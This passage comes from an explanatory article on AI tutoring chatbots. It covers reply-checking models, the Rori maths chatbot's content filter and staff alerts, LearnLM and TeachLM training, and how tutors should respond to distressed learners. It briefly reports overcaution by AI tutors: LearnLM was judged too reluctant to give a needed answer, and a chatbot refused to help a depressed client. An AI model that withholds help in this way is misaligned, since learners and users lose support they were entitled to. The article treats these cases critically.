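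A tutor told to ask fewer questions may give away answers too early. The share of conversations in which this happened rose from 6.0 percent to 9.8 percent, and the researchers suspect that the instructions against too many questions were the reason. That is plausible, but with 100 conversations in each condition, the difference is about four conversations and could easily be chance. The opposite fault, continuing to ask guiding questions when the learner plainly needs an answer, fell from 17.5 percent to 0.8 percent, a change much too large to dismiss as chance.

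### Check replies before sending them

A company that runs its own tutor can have a second model check each draft reply before the learner sees it. The second model reads the draft together with the teacher's instructions and the last few messages. It checks for one problem, such as a question about the learner's life that neither the instructions nor the lesson calls for. If it finds nothing, the software sends the draft. Otherwise the tutor writes another, and if that fails too, the software can replace the question with a fixed one, such as "Can you explain that in your own words?"

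The rejected drafts shouldn't remain in the conversation that the model receives. A chatbot's own questions about feelings may make it more likely to ask more, so keeping the drafts would undo part of the benefit of rejecting them.

Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, so the learner can start reading almost immediately. If the whole reply has to be checked first, the learner sees nothing until the writing and checking are both finished. In a hypothetical case where writing takes six seconds and checking takes one and a half, the learner would wait seven and a half seconds for a reply, or fifteen if it needed a second draft. A delay like this would be noticeable in a lesson made of short exchanges.

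The check will also stop some good replies, and its false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as with the judge models used for measurement. Each false alarm makes the learner wait, and it may replace a useful question like "Which part feels hardest?" with a worse one. The harness in the *EduWild* trial used no such check, so its improvements came without this delay.

Rori, a mathematics chatbot on WhatsApp used mainly by low-income middle-school students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda, does check its replies. In *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning*, Levonian, Henkel and colleagues (2025) describe adding a conversation to Rori in which GPT-3.5 writes the replies. A filter checks every message from the student and the model. It first looks for unambiguous swear words from a list, then uses an OpenAI model to score the message from 0 to 1 for categories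 such as harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

Between February and May 2024, the filter scored none of the chatbot's replies above 0.044, and the researchers who monitored the conversations found none of them objectionable. This is encouraging about GPT-3.5 in a tightly planned conversation, but it doesn't show how well the filter would catch a bad reply. The filter also looks for content such as harassment, sex and violence rather than personal questions, so it would almost certainly pass "How did it make you feel, and how did you manage those emotions?"

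Rori's design probably does more than its filter to keep the conversation on track. The conversation teaches students that ability grows with practice. It moves through fixed phases, always starts with the same question, and ends after at most ten turns, partly to prevent digressions. It includes questions about the student, such as what they have learned to do well and which mathematics topic they find difficult. But the designers chose those questions, and the lesson uses the answers. After the student names a difficult topic, for example, the chatbot explains how practice could improve their skills in it.

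### What developers can train

Instructions only work if the model follows them, and developers can train it to do so. *LearnLM* (Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google did this with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google gave each training conversation its own system prompt, which described the teaching in that conversation. For example, a prompt might forbid the tutor to reveal the answer, and the tutor would give only hints. The model learned from this to connect the instruction with the behaviour. Vague instructions were counterproductive, because they didn't help the model predict what the tutor would write next, so it learned to ignore them.

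The team then added preference tuning, with raters judging replies by how well they followed the instructions. This worked considerably better than the examples alone, which the team attributes to raters being able to notice subtle differences in a long conversation. The team mixed all this with Gemini's usual training so that the model wouldn't lose its other abilities.

Teaching experts tested the result by playing learners in 49 scenarios. Each expert played the same scenario with LearnLM and another model, for at least ten messages per conversation. A separate group of experts then compared the transcripts and rated their preferences on a seven-point scale. The average strength of their preference for LearnLM was 31 percent over GPT-4o, 13 percent over Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11 percent over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These percentages measure how strongly the experts preferred LearnLM, not how many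 of them did.

The experts who had played the learners also preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, but saw no substantial difference between it and the other two models. Some liked how LearnLM handled distractions, and one wrote that it "didn't let me get away with" them. Others called it patronising or too reluctant to give an answer to a student who needed one. All four models are now old, and the distractions came from the learner rather than from stray personal questions by the tutor.

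Still, the method suits this problem well, though nobody has reported using it for this purpose. Developers could write system prompts that forbid personal questions, pair them with example lessons in which a learner confides something and the tutor keeps teaching, and have raters mark down replies that stray from the lesson. They would also need examples in which a teacher tells the tutor to ask personal questions, so that the model learns to follow the instruction it is given instead of always avoiding the subject.

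Perczel and colleagues instead built TeachLM by training existing models on real lessons, drawing on 100,000 hours of one-to-one tutoring at Polygence. Their technique adjusts only a small number of parameters. In simulated lessons, the training doubled how much students talked and increased the number of turns by 50 percent. It also improved the tutor's questioning style and made the lessons more tailored to the student.

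The reported results don't show whether the more personal lessons contained better-chosen questions about the student or just more of them. A developer using this kind of training could first label the personal questions in the lessons and remove the ones that the teaching never used.

The two teams also disagree about how much instructions can achieve. Perczel and colleagues think that written rules can't capture complex teaching strategies. Modi and colleagues argue that training a separate model for each use is impractical because it is expensive and the underlying models improve so quickly. For personal questions, Modi and colleagues' position seems stronger. Whether such a question is appropriate depends largely on what the teacher has asked for, and a model trained to follow instructions can adapt to teachers who want different things. Developers with access to a model's activations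 could also limit drift there, though this might not change a polite counselling tone.

### Learners who are really distressed

A serious objection to all of these measures is that a tutor that avoids emotional conversations will ignore a student in trouble. A chatbot with a strict rule against discussing feelings might respond to a message about self-harm with another fractions problem.

In the *EduWild* trial, the tutors with the harness asked far fewer questions than the originals, and they ignored signs of confusion, frustration or lack of time in a smaller share of conversations. This is only slightly reassuring, because the harness didn't restrict sympathy and the participants were adults playing a part. It is better to separate the tutor's job from the school's. The tutor can acknowledge an ordinary feeling and continue, while the software alerts a person to anything that suggests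 danger.

Rori filters students' messages. If the filter flags a message as mildly inappropriate, the software removes it from the text the model receives and asks the student to try again. If the message suggests self-harm, threats or sexual content involving minors, the software ends the conversation and emails the staff. It also sends the student a fixed message saying that "a real person needs to look at this" and that someone might contact them. Levonian and colleagues also prepared a procedure for reporting disclosures such as sexual abuse or suicidal thoughts.

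In the main trial, 8,168 students held 8,755 conversations. The filter marked only one of their 54,384 messages as high risk. This was a false alarm, because the message contained violent language that deserved a correction but gave no sign of self-harm. The staff never had to use the reporting procedure. The trial shows that such a system can run for thousands of students without constant interruptions, but the authors acknowledge that it can't show whether the system would help a student in danger.

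It does suggest that a school could manage the extra alerts from a more sensitive filter. About 0.31 percent of the students' messages, or roughly 170 in eleven weeks, scored at least 0.1 in some category, so a person reading all of them would have had about two a day. A tutor that discusses body image would lead to more alerts, but reading a few harmless messages is worthwhile if fewer serious ones are missed. False alarms would be worse for students if each one also ended the lesson, so the less certain cases should go to a reader without stopping the conversation.

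Levonian and colleagues defend not letting the model improvise a reply to a serious disclosure, but they don't think ending the conversation is ideal. They suggest connecting the student to a person, either in the chat or at the school. That would also address the complaint of the psychologist who saw a chatbot's refusal to help a depressed client as abandonment. The fixed message can at least be kind and include a crisis line.

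A filter like Rori's would probably let ordinary sadness through, because loneliness isn't one of its categories. The tutor has to handle that itself. When the user in the therapist transcript felt lonely at seeing people act like good friends only online, ChatGPT asked about anxiety and low self-esteem. A tutor could reply like this instead:

> Seeing other people look so close can feel lonely. You've also noticed that comments show two people are in touch, but not how well they know each other. Suppose Amir and Leo comment on each other's posts every day but never meet. What can't you tell about their friendship from the comments?

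The first sentence acknowledges the feeling without claiming that the chatbot understands it or that most people share it. The second recognizes the learner's remark as a good observation about the subject. The question is about two invented people, so the learner can show their understanding without revealing anything else about themselves. An automatic check might block this reply because it contains the words "lonely" and "friendship". That is a reason to have the check judge whose feelings and friendships the question is about.

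Some teachers would want the tutor to add another sentence of sympathy or offer to pause. Either would be fine, provided that the learner decides whether to say more. A permanent button for contacting someone at the school would let learners talk to a person without the tutor suggesting it each time.

If the learner mentions the loneliness again, the tutor should pause the lesson, say that it can wait and name someone they can talk to. The school has to supply that name, since a chatbot might make one up. If the learner writes that they are lonely all the time and can't see the point of anything, the software should take over, show the fixed message and alert a member of staff. This may happen late at night, when nobody at the school is reading alerts, so the message should say when someone will see the alert and who can help before then.
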